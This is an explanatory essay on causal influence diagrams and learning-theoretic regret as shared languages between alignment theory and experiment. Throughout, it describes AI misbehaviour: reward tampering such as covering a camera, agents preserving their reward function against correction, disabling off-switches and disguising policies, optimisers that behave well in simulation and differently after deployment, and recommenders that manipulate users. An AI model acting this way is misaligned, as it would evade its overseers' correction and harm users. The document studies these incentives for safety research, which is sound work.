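# Causal influence diagrams and other formal tools as shared languages between alignment theory and experiment

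## Two research traditions and what a shared formal language would have to do

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. One group of researchers, who work on agent foundations, looks for mathematical accounts of agency, goals and reasoning, because they expect very capable AI to be dangerous unless people understand these things before building it. A much larger group trains and tests existing models. The theorists have often stated their worries in words or in mathematics about idealised agents, and experimenters have had no obvious way to check them.

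Several formal tools might close that gap. Perhaps the most developed is the causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects that marks which variables an agent decides and which determine its utility. It builds on structural causal models, a general method for reasoning about interventions. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data, supplies other candidates. Researchers might use such a tool to restate the worry that an AI would resist shutdown as a claim about a particular graph and experiment, though people dispute whether that claim would express the same worry.

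### Theorists and experimenters

Alex Altair (2025) describes the theorists' way of working frankly in *Agent foundations*. He reads mathematics books, thinks hard, and tries to formulate and prove theorems, and he has never felt that he needed an experiment next. He argues that powerful agents do not exist yet, that nobody should build one to get data, and that today's models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He also thinks that the field is short of understanding rather than information, because the answers already follow from what people know, much as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. His example is Alan Turing, who worked out what computation is in 1936, apparently without help from experiments.

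The agent-foundations group Dovetail similarly bets in *Our research agenda* that mathematics, rather than the exploration of existing models, is an efficient way to understand the properties that make a system safe or unsafe. It separately bets that people will be able to apply the resulting theorems to the AI systems society builds. The group concedes that its problems lack well-defined success criteria.

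An anonymous critic replied to Altair that humans and current language models are both agents to some degree and can both be studied now, so there is little reason to trust a theory about the first powerful AI if it explains nothing about either. The critic also doubted the comparison with Turing, since computation may be exceptional in having a compact definition at all. Another commenter responded that first-principles thinking gave science information theory, the Turing machine and Einstein's account of simultaneity. Those examples are a fair reply to the charge that armchair work never succeeds, but they give less support to the comparison with Turing, because Altair himself says the field is still unsure which mathematical objects are the right ones.

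Experimenters proceed by trial and measurement. In its third annual review of technical AI safety, published in December 2025, Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by optimising their output. The figure is rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, but any reasonable estimate for agent foundations would be much lower.

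The experimenters' loop now takes so little time and compute that AI agents can run it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 each took on one failure, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or compliance with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). An agent searched the literature, proposed a remedy, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, scored the result on safety benchmarks and began again. The agents raised several benchmark scores while largely preserving general capability, and giving them human-written ideas as a starting point did not help. This automation depended on the failures being well characterised, which in practice means that somebody had already devised a way to score them. Most of the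 theorists' concerns could not be scored when the theorists first raised them.

### The theorists' concerns

Reward tampering occurs when an agent that learns from a reward signal takes control of the process that produces the signal instead of doing the task its designers intended. For example, a robot rewarded whenever its camera shows a clean floor could cover the camera with a picture of a clean floor.

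Convergent instrumental goals are subgoals that help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Examples are staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping the final goal unchanged. If capable agents adopt them, an AI could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile aim.

An agent is corrigible if it allows its developers to correct it, modify it or shut it down. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) states that an agent optimising for a goal has instrumental reasons to resist, so corrigibility gets harder to maintain as capability grows.

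An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and can be changed by it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this agent with someone playing a video game, who is outside the game, can hold all of it in mind, and never has to think about their own brain.

Inner misalignment arises when training rewards one objective but produces a model that pursues another. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a closely related problem, which they call "subsystem alignment". They add that an optimiser that emerges by accident in this way has an instrumental incentive to look aligned.

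Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. An AI may know, for example, that it is being tested. But training on human judgements rewards it for saying whatever the judges find convincing.

Arb Research also summarises the assumptions behind iterative alignment, several of which contradict these concerns. They include that training produces no mesa-optimisers (trained models that run their own optimisation and so could be internally misaligned), that a model will find it hard to deceive without practice, and that it learns roughly human concepts. If these assumptions all hold, inner misalignment hardly arises and ELK becomes much easier. The two groups therefore disagree about facts as well as method, and an experiment could provide evidence about those facts if both sides accepted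 its definitions.

Some researchers already work between the two traditions. The same review describes an agenda that tries to prove under what conditions powerful systems would, for example, seek power, and then to test the hypotheses where feasible. On the practical side, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has asked for a theory of training good enough to forecast when a model is likely to develop scheming tendencies, so that developers could intervene before any harm.

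### Trading zones

Physics has a comparable division between theorists and experimenters, who have separate journals, conferences and standards of demonstration. In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Peter Galison asks how the two groups cooperate. He takes his answer from anthropology, where peoples who trade must agree on the terms of exchange but not on what the goods mean. He calls the setting for this kind of local coordination a trading zone. A reduced common language, or interlanguage, often develops there, ranging from a jargon to a full creole. His main example is the mass of the electron in the early 1900s. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz thought that mass came entirely from the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field. Albert Einstein started from clocks and rulers and did not believe that mechanics reduced to electromagnetism. Although they meant different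 things by "mass", all three accepted that measurements of fast electrons in electric and magnetic fields bore on their theories, and Lorentz was ready to abandon his own hypothesis when early results went against it.

Galison's *Trading with the Enemy* describes a trading zone as small as a single number. Around 1990, string theorists and algebraic geometers each calculated how many curves of the third degree a certain mathematical space contains. The geometers got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists got 317,206,375. Neither group could follow the other's methods, but anyone could see that the results conflicted, and the geometers then found an error in their computer program. The story suggests a rather demanding test for alignment, namely whether there is a quantity that a theorist can derive, an experimenter can measure, and either might get wrong.

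Some AI safety researchers have applied Galison's idea to their own field, with the safety case as the object of exchange. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Applied scientists would supply it with evaluations, basic researchers would use it to identify gaps in knowledge, and regulators would enforce it as a standard. On this account, agent foundations aims directly at safety, but applied scientists find its language largely opaque and its problems remote from present systems, so somebody would have to translate and distil it before they could use it. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the workings of neural networks, needs no such translation because applied scientists can see at once what it is for.

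The scheme depends on safety cases, and its proponents acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write an adequate one for a very capable system. Causal models are more modest, but they already exist, and a small one takes little time to explain.

### A causal model with three variables

Suppose that an AI assistant can either answer a question directly or check its answer first. H is 1 if the question is hard, C is 1 if the assistant checks, and W is 1 if the reply is wrong. A directed graph shows which variables directly cause which. Here arrows run from H to C, from H to W and from C to W. Each variable also has a structural equation, which computes it from its direct causes and some random noise:

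- H is 1 for a random half of all questions.
- C = H, except that on a random 10% of questions the assistant does the reverse.
- W = 1 if U < w(H, C), and 0 otherwise, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and w(H, C) is the error rate in the table.

| | Answers directly (C = 0) | Checks first (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question (H = 0) | 10% | 5% |
| Hard question (H = 1) | 60% | 30% |

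Checking halves the error rate, from 60% to 30% on hard questions and from 10% to 5% on easy ones. But an analyst who only reads the logs will see a higher error rate among the checked replies. Hard questions make up 90% of the checked replies, so 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 27.5% of those replies are wrong. Hard questions make up only 10% of the unchecked replies, so 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 15% of those are wrong.

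If the developers now intervene to make the assistant check every time, they replace the equation for C with C = 1, which removes the arrow from H to C. Half of the checked questions are now easy, so the error rate is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5%. If they forbid checking, the error rate is 35%. The probability of an error is usually written P(W = 1 | C = 1) after observing a check and P(W = 1 | do(C = 1)) after imposing one. The two differ because difficulty influences both checking and errors.

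The equation for C is the assistant's policy, its rule for acting on what it observes. A causal influence diagram would mark C as a decision and add a utility, so that one could ask which policy is best. Training changes the policy, but some other interventions do not. If users begin to send hard questions 80% of the time, for example, the equation for H changes and the overall error rate rises from about 21% to about 28%. Causal modellers represent a shift between training and deployment conditions in this way.

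Structural equations also let researchers answer counterfactual questions about a single case. If the assistant got a hard question wrong without checking, U must have been below 0.60. A checked reply would have been wrong only if U was below 0.30, so a check would have prevented the error with probability 50%. This assumes that the same U applies whether or not the assistant checks. A rival model with an independent random draw for checked replies agrees with every observation and intervention above, but gives a probability of 70%. Researchers who study software can often resolve this ambiguity by fixing the random seed and running the same case with and without the check, but scientists who study patients or economies usually have no way to resolve it.

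Interventions are also useful in agent foundations because they have a defined result even for actions the agent is certain it will not take. The agent gives such an action probability zero, so conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. But intervening assumes that one can separate the agent's decision rule from the world and replace it, and an embedded agent has no such clean boundary.

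### Fidelity, testability and joint use

A formal version of a concern has fidelity if systems that satisfy the definition are free of the problem the theorist feared and systems that violate it have the problem. It is testable if someone can use it to design an experiment, on a system that exists or that people could build, whose result might count against the claim. Joint use means that theorists and experimenters both work with it, and preferably learn from each other by doing so. In another of Galison's examples, the physicist Julian Schwinger learned from wartime radar engineers to relate a device's input to its output and ignore whatever made no difference to the result. He later rebuilt part of quantum electrodynamics on the same principle.

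A definition can easily meet one standard and miss another. Suppose a laboratory defines corrigibility as the share of test runs in which a model leaves its own shutdown script alone. This definition is testable, because anyone can measure that share and the result might be bad. But a model that leaves the script alone only because it recognises the test gets a perfect score, and that is the kind of model theorists worry about. Precision alone is not enough either. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is defined exactly for every computable environment, but it is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. It is also modelled as separate from the environment it acts on, so it lacks fidelity to the problem of embedded agency.

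Joint use is probably the easiest standard to overrate. Dovetail includes causal models in its list of *Mathematical tools*, and *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) files causality and agent foundations under separate headings, but neither list is evidence of actual exchange between the two traditions. Even frequent exchange would not establish fidelity, since Galison's traders prosper without agreeing on what the goods mean. That was not a problem for the physicists, because they all wanted to explain the same deflection of the same electrons, whatever each of them understood by "mass". A theorist who fears deception by a very capable AI and an experimenter who measures deception in a current model may have no such phenomenon in common. If their exchange leaves out the part that would make a powerful system dangerous, their agreement on the rest will not be worth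 much.

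## The case for causal influence diagrams

The worry that a capable AI would resist shutdown rests on what the AI would gain by staying on. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and the other members of the Causal Incentives Working Group, who use causal models to study agents, think many arguments in AI safety are similarly about incentives. An incentive here is what an optimal policy gains from knowing, responding to or controlling some variable. The group proposes drawing the situation as a graph and reading the incentives off it.

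In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues argue that a diagram holds about the right amount of information for this purpose. It specifies what the agent decides, what it knows at the time, what it is trying to achieve, and how these things affect one another through the environment. Analysts can often draw conclusions from this without knowing the implementation details. The researchers also argue that less information is often not enough, because analysts cannot infer some incentives without knowing the causal relationships. In a later post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues leave it to future work to establish exactly which incentives these are.

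### Reading incentives off a graph

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles. Its chance nodes, drawn as circles, represent features of the environment. Its decision nodes, drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices, and its utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent the quantities the agent maximises. Arrows into chance and utility nodes show causal influence. Arrows into decision nodes, called information links, show what the agent knows when it chooses. No arrows leave a utility node. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead used them to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems.

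Consider the assistant that can check its answers. In its diagram, H (hard question) and W (wrong reply) are chance nodes, and C (checking) is the decision. The assistant loses 1 point for a wrong reply and 0.1 points for each check. Arrows run from H to C and W, from C to W, and from both C and W to the utility node. A structural causal influence model adds a function for every node except the decision, to compute its value from its parents and some noise, and a probability distribution for the noise. Once the agent adopts a policy, that policy becomes the decision's function, and the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, with interventions and counterfactuals. The optimal policy here is to check hard questions and answer easy ones directly. Checking a hard question lowers the error rate by 30 percentage points, which raises the expected score by 0.3 points, more than the 0.1-point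 penalty. This policy earns an average of −0.25 points per question.

Everitt and colleagues define four incentives in such a model. A variable has *value of information* if the agent could score higher by observing it before deciding. An assistant that could not see H would do best by checking every question, which scores −0.275, so seeing H is worth 0.025 points.

A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that intervening on the variable would change the decision in some circumstances. H has one because an optimal assistant starts to check when someone swaps an easy question for a hard one.

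A variable has *value of control* if the agent could score higher by setting it. H has this too, since an assistant that made every question easy would score −0.1, but this assistant cannot do so. The fourth concept, the *instrumental control incentive*, accounts for this limit. Let X_d be the value X would have taken under some other decision d. X has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy, expected utility changes when X takes the value X_d while everything else still responds to the actual decision. For example, suppose the assistant checks its reply to a hard question and takes the score penalty for checking, but gets the error rate of an unchecked reply. Its expected score falls from −0.4 to −0.7, so W has an instrumental control incentive. H has none, because the assistant's decisions don't affect it.

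Each incentive has a graphical criterion, which anyone can apply without the numbers:

| Incentive on X | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Value of information | X comes before the decision and would be a requisite observation if the agent could see it |
| Response incentive | A directed path runs from X to the decision, once the nonrequisite information links are gone |
| Value of control | A directed path runs from X to a utility node, once the nonrequisite information links are gone |
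| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, or ends at X if X is the utility node |

An observation is requisite if it can still provide information about the utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The test for this is d-separation, which checks whether any path in the graph can carry information between the observation and that utility. A known variable blocks a path if the path runs straight through it or forks there. A variable where two arrows on the path meet blocks it unless the agent knows that variable or one of its effects.

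A second example from the same paper shows why the information links need this pruning. A university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race affects which school an applicant attended, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects the grade, while gender affects none of these. Gender is an input to the predictor but doesn't help predict the grade, so its information link is pruned and gender has no response incentive. Race does have one, even though it is not an input, because it influences the school and the school is informative. If every optimal policy responds to race in this way, then every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing an applicant's race would change some predictions. Removing the school from the predictor's inputs removes the incentive.

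Everitt and colleagues prove all four criteria sound and complete for graphs with one decision. Soundness means that if a graph fails the criterion, no model with that graph has the incentive. Completeness means that if a graph meets the criterion, at least one model with that graph has the incentive, so no criterion based on the graph alone could rule out more. A graph can therefore be used to prove that an incentive is absent, but not that it is present in a particular model. For example, if the assistant lost 0.5 points for each check, the optimal assistant would never check, and H would have neither value of information nor a response incentive, although the graph would be the same.

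### A recommender that shapes its users

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. The user's original opinions influence a model of those opinions, which the system uses to choose posts. The posts and the original opinions determine the user's influenced opinions. The posts and the influenced opinions determine the clicks.

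The only information link, from the model of the user to the choice of posts, is requisite, so no link needs pruning. The original opinions and the model both have directed paths to the decision, so both admit a response incentive. The designers want this, since the system is supposed to suit its posts to the user. Every chance node leads to clicks and so admits value of control, but the system cannot change the opinions the user started with. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks themselves lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility, so the system may gain by changing what the user thinks.

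Suppose that a moderate user clicks on 50% of apolitical posts and 40% of political ones, but that seeing political posts polarises the user, who then clicks on 80% of them. A system that maximises clicks will show political posts. If the user's opinions stayed moderate, the click rate on those posts would be only 40%, lower than for apolitical posts, so the system gains from showing them only because they change the user's opinions.

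The designers remove the incentive by changing the utility node to predicted clicks and replacing the arrow from the influenced opinions with one from the model of the original opinions. No path then leads from the influenced opinions to the utility, so by soundness there can be no instrumental control incentive on them. The path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the system still has a reason to show posts the user would like. With the numbers above, it predicts click rates of 40% for political posts and 50% for apolitical ones, so it chooses the apolitical ones.

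Drawing the new arrow is easier than building a system that matches it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor must estimate what the original user would click on, and that a model trained on ordinary browsing data may already include the effects of earlier posts. They suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would receive if the system offered that post individually. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines the target more carefully as the clicks the user would give after seeing only content that changes no opinions. Nobody can observe those clicks directly because real users have seen real posts, so developers would have to infer them under further assumptions about how opinions drift.

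The redesign also does not prevent side effects of the system's choices. Suppose another moderate user already clicks on 60% of political posts. The redesigned system shows political posts, and this user becomes polarised although the system gains nothing by it. Carey introduces the *impact incentive* for this case, which exists if every optimal policy moves a variable away from its value under some baseline policy. A graph admits one whenever the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, as they still are here. Designers could instead penalise any departure from the baseline, but the penalty would give the system a reason to control opinions to keep them from changing. Which design is better depends on whether the designers object to manipulation or to any change in the user. "The recommender should not manipulate people" does not settle that, and trying to draw a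 graph makes the ambiguity obvious.

### Two ways to tamper with a reward

Theorists had proposed several remedies for reward tampering without always making clear what each one prevented or assumed. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, published in *Synthese* in 2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues set out to clarify both with causal influence diagrams. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward.

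Reward tampering takes two forms. An agent tampers with its reward function if it improperly changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains this program. It tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but corrupts the information the program receives, as a cleaning robot does when it covers its camera.

In the usual diagram, the agent's action affects the next state and the state determines the reward. To represent tampering with the reward function, the paper adds a node for the implemented reward function at each time step. The action can now raise the reward through the state, as the designers intend, or through the next reward function. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area on a small grid. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. If the agent crosses the user's square,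 the user corrects the reward function. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Design | Change in the graph | Incentive that may remain | Optimal behaviour on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | None | To change the reward function | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Current reward function, planning for later changes | Later reward functions stop feeding the rewards but still guide later actions | To preserve the reward function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
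| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Later reward functions feed neither the rewards nor the planned actions | None concerning the reward function | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The user's true preferences, which the agent cannot alter, feed the rewards | To make the user's data more informative | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
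| Counterfactual reward function | The rewards come from the program that a fixed safe policy would have led to | To make the actual program more informative about the hypothetical one | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second and third designs differ in one path through the graph. Both agents score imagined futures with their current reward function, an idea that goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, so neither gains directly from a later reward function that gives higher rewards. But tomorrow's reward function will determine tomorrow's action, which leads to states that today's reward function scores. An agent that plans for this protects its reward function from everyone, including the user, which makes it safe from tampering and also incorrigible. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would determine all later actions has no such reason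 to protect it. Designers who want protection against accidents might prefer the agent that preserves its reward function, and those who expect to make corrections should prefer the other.

The analysis also revealed assumptions that Everitt and colleagues say would be easy to miss without the graph. The reward function must be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For the agent that plans ahead, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction. In both designs, the current reward function must score only states of the world, not later versions of itself.

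Tampering with inputs needs a different solution. An agent can keep a copy of its reward program and query it about imagined states, but the relation between the world and the camera is much harder to query because it is a fact about the world. The diagram for this case adds a node for that relation, and the path of concern runs from the action through the relation to the observation and the reward. In the grid example, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its own lens and walk to the goal area.

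One remedy lets the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. A suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward only an agent that has followed that policy. But a designer who could write such a function could usually write the policy instead. The other remedy, proposed by Bill Hibbard, computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state. An agent that has covered its own lens still needs an accurate picture of the world to predict what it will see later, so its beliefs can still track the real diamonds. The agent could then raise its reward by changing its predictive model, which the designers must prevent, as before, by having it plan as if the present model would stay in use. They must also supply a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, which is close to the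 problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

A missing path stays missing however capable the agent becomes. The theorists wanted this kind of guarantee, and locks or encryption around the reward process do not provide it, because a capable enough agent may get past them. But the guarantee does not cover how to specify a good reward function, and Everitt and colleagues restrict it to outer alignment, which concerns the training process rather than the objective a trained model ends up with. It also depends on how the diagram is labelled, since the same grid contains no tampering if it is drawn as an ordinary decision process with no node marked as the reward function.

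### Checking a diagram against behaviour

The group has compared some of its diagrams with what algorithms do. Eric Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose actions a person may override or interrupt. In the analysis, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, the decision node is the agent's whole policy and another node represents the interruption scheme. Learning algorithms differ in which causal arrows their update rules take into account. Black-box optimisers, such as evolutionary strategies, respond to all of them, and the diagram predicts that they will both disable an off-switch and disguise their policy. It predicts that Q-learning, which assumes in its updates that the next action will be the best one, will do neither, and that one version of another algorithm, SARSA, will disable the switch but not disguise its policy.

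The predictions held in small gridworlds. In one new environment, where an agent had to behave well in a simulation before being deployed, the black-box optimisers behaved well in the simulation and stopped once deployed. This is a good result by the standard of testability, because the diagrams distinguished similar-looking algorithms and any of the predictions could have failed. But the agents were tiny and their update rules were known exactly, which made the right graph unusually easy to find.

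### Safety proposals in one notation

The group also wanted diagrams to help people compare proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) redrew about a dozen frameworks for training or deploying AI as diagrams. In two of them, reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent learns what a person wants, so a newcomer could easily take them for the same idea.

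In reward modelling, a person gives feedback on the agent's past behaviour, and a model trained on that feedback issues the rewards. The person's preferences affect the rewards only through the feedback. In CIRL, the human and the agent act in a shared environment and maximise the same reward, which depends directly on the human's preferences. The agent never sees this reward and has to infer it from what the human does. The graph for reward modelling has a directed path from the agent's actions through the feedback to its reward, so the agent may gain by influencing the feedback. In CIRL, the human's actions are evidence about the reward but do not define it.

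Debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, needs a diagram with two agents. The question and the earlier statements inform each new statement, the statements influence the judgement, and the judgement decides which system gets the reward. Each system therefore has a reason to influence the judge. The diagram doesn't show whether telling the truth is the best way to do this, because that depends on people and arguments.

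The paper applies the same reading to systems that answer questions about the future. If a system is rewarded when its answer comes true, and the answer can affect what happens, the system may gain by making a self-fulfilling prophecy. It might predict that a company's shares will become worthless, and so cause investors to sell. A "counterfactual oracle" is instead rewarded according to what would have happened if nobody had read the answer. This removes the path from the answer through the actual world to the reward, and with it the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

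### What is inside the boxes

In a 2019 online discussion of the frameworks paper, Charlie Steiner, who had tried to design his own diagrams for value learning, said he did not find them very useful. He argued that each box stands for a complicated function, and that the boxes' contents usually hold far more information about an AI system than the connections between them. People can also divide the same operation into boxes in different ways, which makes the diagrams hard to compare. He cited the diagrams for CIRL and for iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which a person combines the answers of weaker systems to train a stronger one. He added that if readers need the text to understand a diagram, perhaps the text is enough.

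Everitt agreed that the division into boxes is a choice, and said that the boxes in most of the diagrams had been split and merged several times. He thought that CIRL and IDA are hard to compare because CIRL is a broad idea and IDA is a fairly detailed training procedure, and that a diagram only makes this existing mismatch noticeable. He did not claim that these were the only diagrams worth drawing, but he had tried information-flow diagrams and found that they lacked the formal semantics that causal graphs have.

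The soundness theorems provide a better answer to Steiner's first point than Everitt gave. If no path runs from the decision through a variable to the utility, there is no instrumental control incentive on that variable, whatever the boxes contain. If a path does exist, Steiner is right that the contents determine whether there is an incentive. His point also applies to missing arrows, since leaving one out makes a claim about what a box contains. In the redesigned recommender, the absence of an arrow from influenced opinions to predicted clicks means that the click predictor has not absorbed the effects of earlier posts, which someone has to verify by examining the predictor. Another commenter made much the same complaint about counterfactual oracles, asking how the automated system that scores the answers would be safe from manipulation. Everitt accepted that the argument holds only under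 such assumptions.

Steiner's second point is more serious than the case of CIRL and IDA suggests, because the problem can arise within a single system. Carey gives an example he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learner estimates how much reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. An analyst can draw it as an agent that maximises reward, in which case the next state lies between the decision and the utility and admits an instrumental control incentive. The analyst can also draw only the component that picks the highest estimate. That component's utility is the estimate, which depends on the present state and the action, so its effect on the next state becomes a side effect with no such incentive. Both drawings describe the same machine, and any harmful influence on the next state could be just as finely tuned to the machine's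 objective. Everitt and colleagues report a similar problem with actor-critic systems, where one component chooses actions and another scores them. The actor behaves as if it wants to control the state, though it does not meet the single-agent criterion.

A diagram that shows no problem is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone has shown that it represents the system correctly. Carey hopes that mechanised causal graphs, which add nodes for the rules that set each variable, will reduce this dependence on the analyst, but he notes that the graphs still depend on which variables count as mechanisms.

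The commenter who doubted the oracles also questioned the frameworks paper's claim that an agent whose learning has stopped still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, so that incentives in the diagram can predict its behaviour. The commenter objected that a trained agent may pursue an objective that differs from the training objective. Everitt called this a fair point and said that the claim should probably be weaker. This matters a great deal for fidelity, because for a theorist whose main fear is inner misalignment, a diagram of the training objective describes the wrong agent. The diagram is still useful for showing what training rewards, since an objective that rewards manipulation will tend to encourage it even if the resulting agent pursues a different objective.

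### Who uses the diagrams

The group reports some success in spreading the notation. Everitt and colleagues list other researchers who used the diagrams to analyse agents with no incentive to break out of their box, to explain reward learning that an agent cannot influence, and to design agents indifferent to human intervention. Most of this use is theoretical. The group also maintains PyCID, a software library that computes optimal policies and checks the graphical criteria.

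Carey acknowledges the shortage of experiments, counting only a handful of later works that try to use the incentive concepts in practice. He suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, developers need either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or an account of how opinions would evolve without it. Most leading AI systems at the time did not use explicit causal models, and data on users is expensive. The criteria also show only whether an incentive can exist, while safety often depends on how strong it is. He recommends that researchers start from a safety problem such as control and use the graphs where they help.

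*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the models with explicit constraints on decisions and open inputs that have no fixed probabilities. Modellers can then join small models into larger ones, or take models apart to solve them faster. The processes repeat over time and can include how the agent forms memories, whereas standard models of partly observed environments assume that the agent forms its beliefs rationally. This brings the formalism a little closer to describing agents with limited cognition, but the paper covers only single agents, and its examples are consumers deciding how much to save.

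## The case for definitions from learning theory

A causal influence diagram shows what an optimal policy would gain in an environment whose causal structure someone has already specified. A real agent has to learn how its environment works, with limited data and computing power. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at the Technion in Haifa, believes that alignment depends on a mathematical theory of such agents, including proofs of how well they can learn. She calls her programme the learning-theoretic agenda.

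### Why Kosoy wants a theory of agents

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes an agent as a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to plan towards its goals. She sees such agents as the danger, but thinks people will also need aligned ones powerful enough to defend them against unaligned ones. She wants models in which researchers can prove that a design is aligned, or at least support the claim with strong conjectures, as cryptographers do. People would then only have to check whether the assumptions hold in the real system. Even a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is easy to guess, so checking the assumptions could still be a lot of work.

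Kosoy explained the alternative in an interview with Will Petillo. He introduces it with questions such as whether power-seeking follows from wanting things or is a human quirk, and says that disagreements over such loosely worded questions become "a clash of intuitions". Kosoy likewise thinks that arguments over whether a design is safe currently come down to hand-waving. Some people cite the boat-racing program that drove in circles to collect points, and others reply that a toy game is nothing like the real world. She argues that there will always be some such difference until an AI is close to being an existential risk, when it may be too late to act. She thinks the evidence would be much harder to dismiss if a theory implied that most learning systems will misgeneralise in a particular way and experimenters then found this in real systems.

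She also doubts that extrapolating from experiments alone is safe. A trend may hold for years and then break at a phase transition, or developers may switch to a different kind of algorithm. She compares AI with climate change, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If scientists knew only that carbon dioxide and temperature were correlated, people could argue indefinitely about what caused the warming, and she thinks AI researchers have little more than correlations of this kind.

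Like Altair, Kosoy suspects that mathematics could answer the main questions without new data, since algorithms are mathematical objects and physics already describes the world they act in. But she would rather have both theory and experiment, with experimenters finding phenomena for theorists to explain and theorists telling experimenters which questions matter most. She told Petillo that this exchange hardly existed in alignment, and that her own work had much less contact with experiments than singular learning theory, a separate approach to neural networks, did. She hoped to set up her own experimental group but had not yet done so.

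### Regret

The basic quantity in the agenda is regret, which is simplest to define in a bandit problem. In each round, a learner picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward that the learner doesn't know. Regret after T rounds is T times the average reward of the best arm, minus the learner's expected total reward. A regret bound is an upper limit on regret that holds in every environment in some class.

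One well-known algorithm, UCB, adds a bonus to the average reward it has observed from each arm and picks the arm with the highest total. An arm's bonus shrinks as the learner tries that arm more often. The learner therefore either picks a good arm or soon finds out that its estimate was too optimistic. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the standard bound for this algorithm. With two arms and rewards between −1 and 1, regret is at most about 42,000 over a million rounds, or 0.042 per round. Over 100 million rounds it is at most 0.005 per round, so the learner ends up doing almost as well as if it had known the best arm from the start. No algorithm can improve much on this bound, because for each one there is some environment in which its regret is at least proportional to the square root of the number of rounds.

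Kosoy defines learning in terms of regret. An agent has learned a fact once it behaves as well as it would if it knew the fact. A regret bound therefore shows which facts an agent can learn and how much data it needs. For example, the designers of an AI that is supposed to learn human values should want to know whether it could learn them from the available data in a reasonable time. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible worlds, and does well on average across those worlds. But people live in only one world, so Kosoy wants a guarantee that applies to each world separately.

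An agent can have low regret and still be unsafe, because regret measures performance only on the reward the analyst wrote down. If that reward is wrong, an agent that quickly learns to maximise it could be very dangerous. Kosoy makes the same point about AIXI, which would be extremely powerful and, without the right utility function, extremely unsafe.

### Traps

A trap is an action with irreversible consequences. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads permanently to a place where it earns 1 point per round, and the other to a place where it earns nothing. The good door is on the left in one possible environment and on the right in the other. If the agent tosses a coin, its expected regret over 1,000 rounds is 500 in both environments. Any other policy does worse in one of them. Over a million rounds the expected regret is 500,000, so regret per round never falls below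 0.5. The agent learns which door was the right one, but only after it can no longer use the information.

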